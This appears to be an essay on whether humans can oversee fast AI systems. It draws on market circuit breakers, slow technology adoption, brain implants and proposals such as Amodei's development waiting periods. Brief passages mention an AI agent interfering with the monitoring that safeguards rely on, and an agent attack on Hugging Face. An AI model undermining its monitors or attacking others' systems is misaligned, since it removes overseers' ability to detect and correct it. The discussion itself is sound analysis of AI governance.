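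No trader could have understood this in time to act. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose. No such rule covered individual shares, and some continued to fall. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

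The SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. If a share moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. A more refined system, which prevents trades outside a moving price band, began in April 2013. In March 2020, separate rules for the whole market halted American trading for 15 minutes on each of four days, as prices fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

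People took weeks or years to write the rules for halting trading, and exchanges' computers apply them within a fraction of a second. Regulators do not have to think as fast as trading programs, because they decide in advance when trading should stop. This is strong evidence that people can control a fast machine without matching its speed.

A badly chosen rule can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that ended stock trading for the day if the market fell 7%. The breaker tripped twice in the first four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The government suspended the rule the same week.

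Circuit breakers are also easier to design for markets than for AI. A price is a single number that everyone can see, and a trading program normally cannot switch off the exchange's safeguard. Some warning signs in AI are just as clear, such as an internet connection from a system that should have none. Others, such as a model giving subtly bad advice, have no obvious measure. An AI agent might also interfere with the monitoring that a breaker relies on, and the weakness that METR and Redwood reported in October could have made that possible.

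### Slow adoption as a source of time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people will have decades to adapt. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A new model may appear within months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, reorganise its work and settle who is liable for mistakes.

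Electricity is their main precedent. Power stations began to supply American customers in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

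Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the premise that people can keep up with AI only through biological change, since knowledge and tools have already made people far more capable. They expect AI to become one of those tools. They think much of people's future work will be directing and supervising AI, using audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

Slow adoption by customers does not protect against a system that acts directly on other people's computers, as the incidents of 2026 showed. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal test, before any hospital or factory had to decide whether to trust the agents involved. AI companies also adopt their own products much faster than factory owners adopt new technology. At OpenAI, the amount of agent work that the average researcher directs rose more than tenfold in less than a year.

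Their confidence in ordinary security measures held up better. Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew of its own part. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the attack had done little tangible damage, though he expected more capable systems to cause far more harm if they behaved the same way.

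### Kurzweil's answer to Hawking

In 2001, 13 years before his BBC interview, Hawking proposed two ways for people to keep up with machines. He recommended genetic engineering to increase human intelligence, and direct connections between brains and computers so that artificial brains would assist people rather than oppose them. The second does not depend on genetic change, so at that time he evidently did not think biology was the only way to keep up.

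In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) called genetic engineering absurdly slow because machines would pass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up. Embryo selection has the same problem. Kurzweil added that even an improved brain would still rely on connections between neurons, and he estimated that electronic circuits were already 100 million times as fast as those connections.

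He welcomed Hawking's second suggestion and proposed microscopic robots that would enter the brain without surgery, communicate wirelessly with its neurons, and add trillions of connections. But he expected even this to keep people level with AI only until about mid-century. After that, nearly all the thinking in a combined mind would take place in the artificial part.

This is a weak defence of human control, because it does not explain what the biological part would still decide. If 99.999% of a mind's thinking is artificial, the biological part would have the same difficulty supervising the rest that people have supervising a faster machine. Kurzweil's reassurance rests instead on his view that AI is a product of human civilisation, and that people could shape it to reflect their values if they could agree on them.

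Existing implants are far from what he described. In 2023, two research groups in California reported devices that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute by trying to speak. That was a remarkable advance for the patients, but ordinary conversation is about 150 words a minute. Implants would also need to do something different to help with supervision. The 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face case were too many for anyone to read, and a monitoring program that reported the first few suspicious ones would have helped more than a faster reader.

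### Is the gap widening?

According to Inc. Russia, a 2026 paper in *Science China Information Sciences* describes a mismatch in evolutionary pace between biology and machines. Human brains reached roughly their present size 300,000 years ago and have changed little since. Neurons fire at most 100 to 200 times a second. Developers, by contrast, can redesign an AI system and release it worldwide within weeks.

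The paper counts both human bodies and social institutions among the things that cannot keep up, but institutions respond far faster than bodies evolve. The brain has stayed much the same for 300,000 years, while the response times in the table range from nine days to just over five years. Grouping the two together makes the problem seem hopeless, even though people can control some of the delays.

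The gap can still widen without any institution getting slower. Suppose a law always takes 63 months from proposal to enforcement, as the AI Act did. The time horizon would double nine times in that period if it doubles every seven months, and 21 times if it doubles every three. To keep it to nine doublings at the faster rate, legislators would have to finish in 27 months.

The paper partly accounts for this by proposing levels of oversight that take effect when technology reaches certain measurable points, whatever the date. The first level would require developers to disclose their computing power and the origin of their training data. The next would begin once AI forms a working loop with the human body or nervous system, and would give users the right to disconnect a device at any time. Such triggers allow legislators to settle the response before they need it.

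The paper also proposes using wearable devices and brain-computer interfaces to develop human abilities faster than natural selection can. It warns that if only wealthy people can afford such devices, inequality would extend from income to physical and mental ability. Some people could then keep up with machines while many could not, and control of the machines would hardly rest with people in general.

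### Slowing the machines down

If people and institutions cannot respond faster, AI development can be slowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in the capabilities of AI models so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He favoured checkpoints at which a model that reaches a certain level of ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further. Wiener argued for much the same thing in 1960, writing that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

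ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Both companies have since accepted some delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said no safety incident had caused the delay and the company was moving engineers from capabilities to safety and monitoring. Smaller research projects continued. At METR's faster rate, six weeks is about half the doubling time.

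Amodei also wants to limit how soon new AI systems can help build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei asks Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

To see what such a wait might do, suppose a company builds a new model in four months, each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and work on the next model cannot start until the wait is over. For simplicity, the time to build a model stays fixed.

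| Wait before a new model may do research | Models per year | Speed of research after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 | 3.4 times |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 3.0 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.0 times |

The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could continue its research with the previous model during the wait. But this kind of delay would still slow the feedback in Good's intelligence explosion, whereas a single six-week pause would only postpone all later progress by six weeks.

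Competition limits how long one company can wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called a six-week wait very substantial, because only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic adds to this pressure by racing towards superintelligence itself, which leads others to race too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become.

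President Donald Trump said in late September that the United States would not slow AI development, and Shamik, in *'Accuracy in language'*, notes his argument that tighter restrictions could hold AI back. His government has instead asked companies to monitor their models more closely. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump chose a leader for a federal AI task force on 4 October, five days after he and six companies signed a voluntary accord.

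The task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, they may notice the next incident sooner, but the deadlines would not slow AI progress.

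Amodei wants a law to make the wait mandatory because it would then apply to every American company at once. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that such a law would depend entirely on the regulator. He says Amodei has no plan for checking the officials who could stop AI development. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules in their favour.

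How soon a government could impose a wait depends largely on the powers it already has. The SEC approved circuit breakers in only 35 days in 2010 because it had long-standing authority over the exchanges. An AI agency with the power to extend a waiting period could act about as quickly, but Congress would have to grant that power first.
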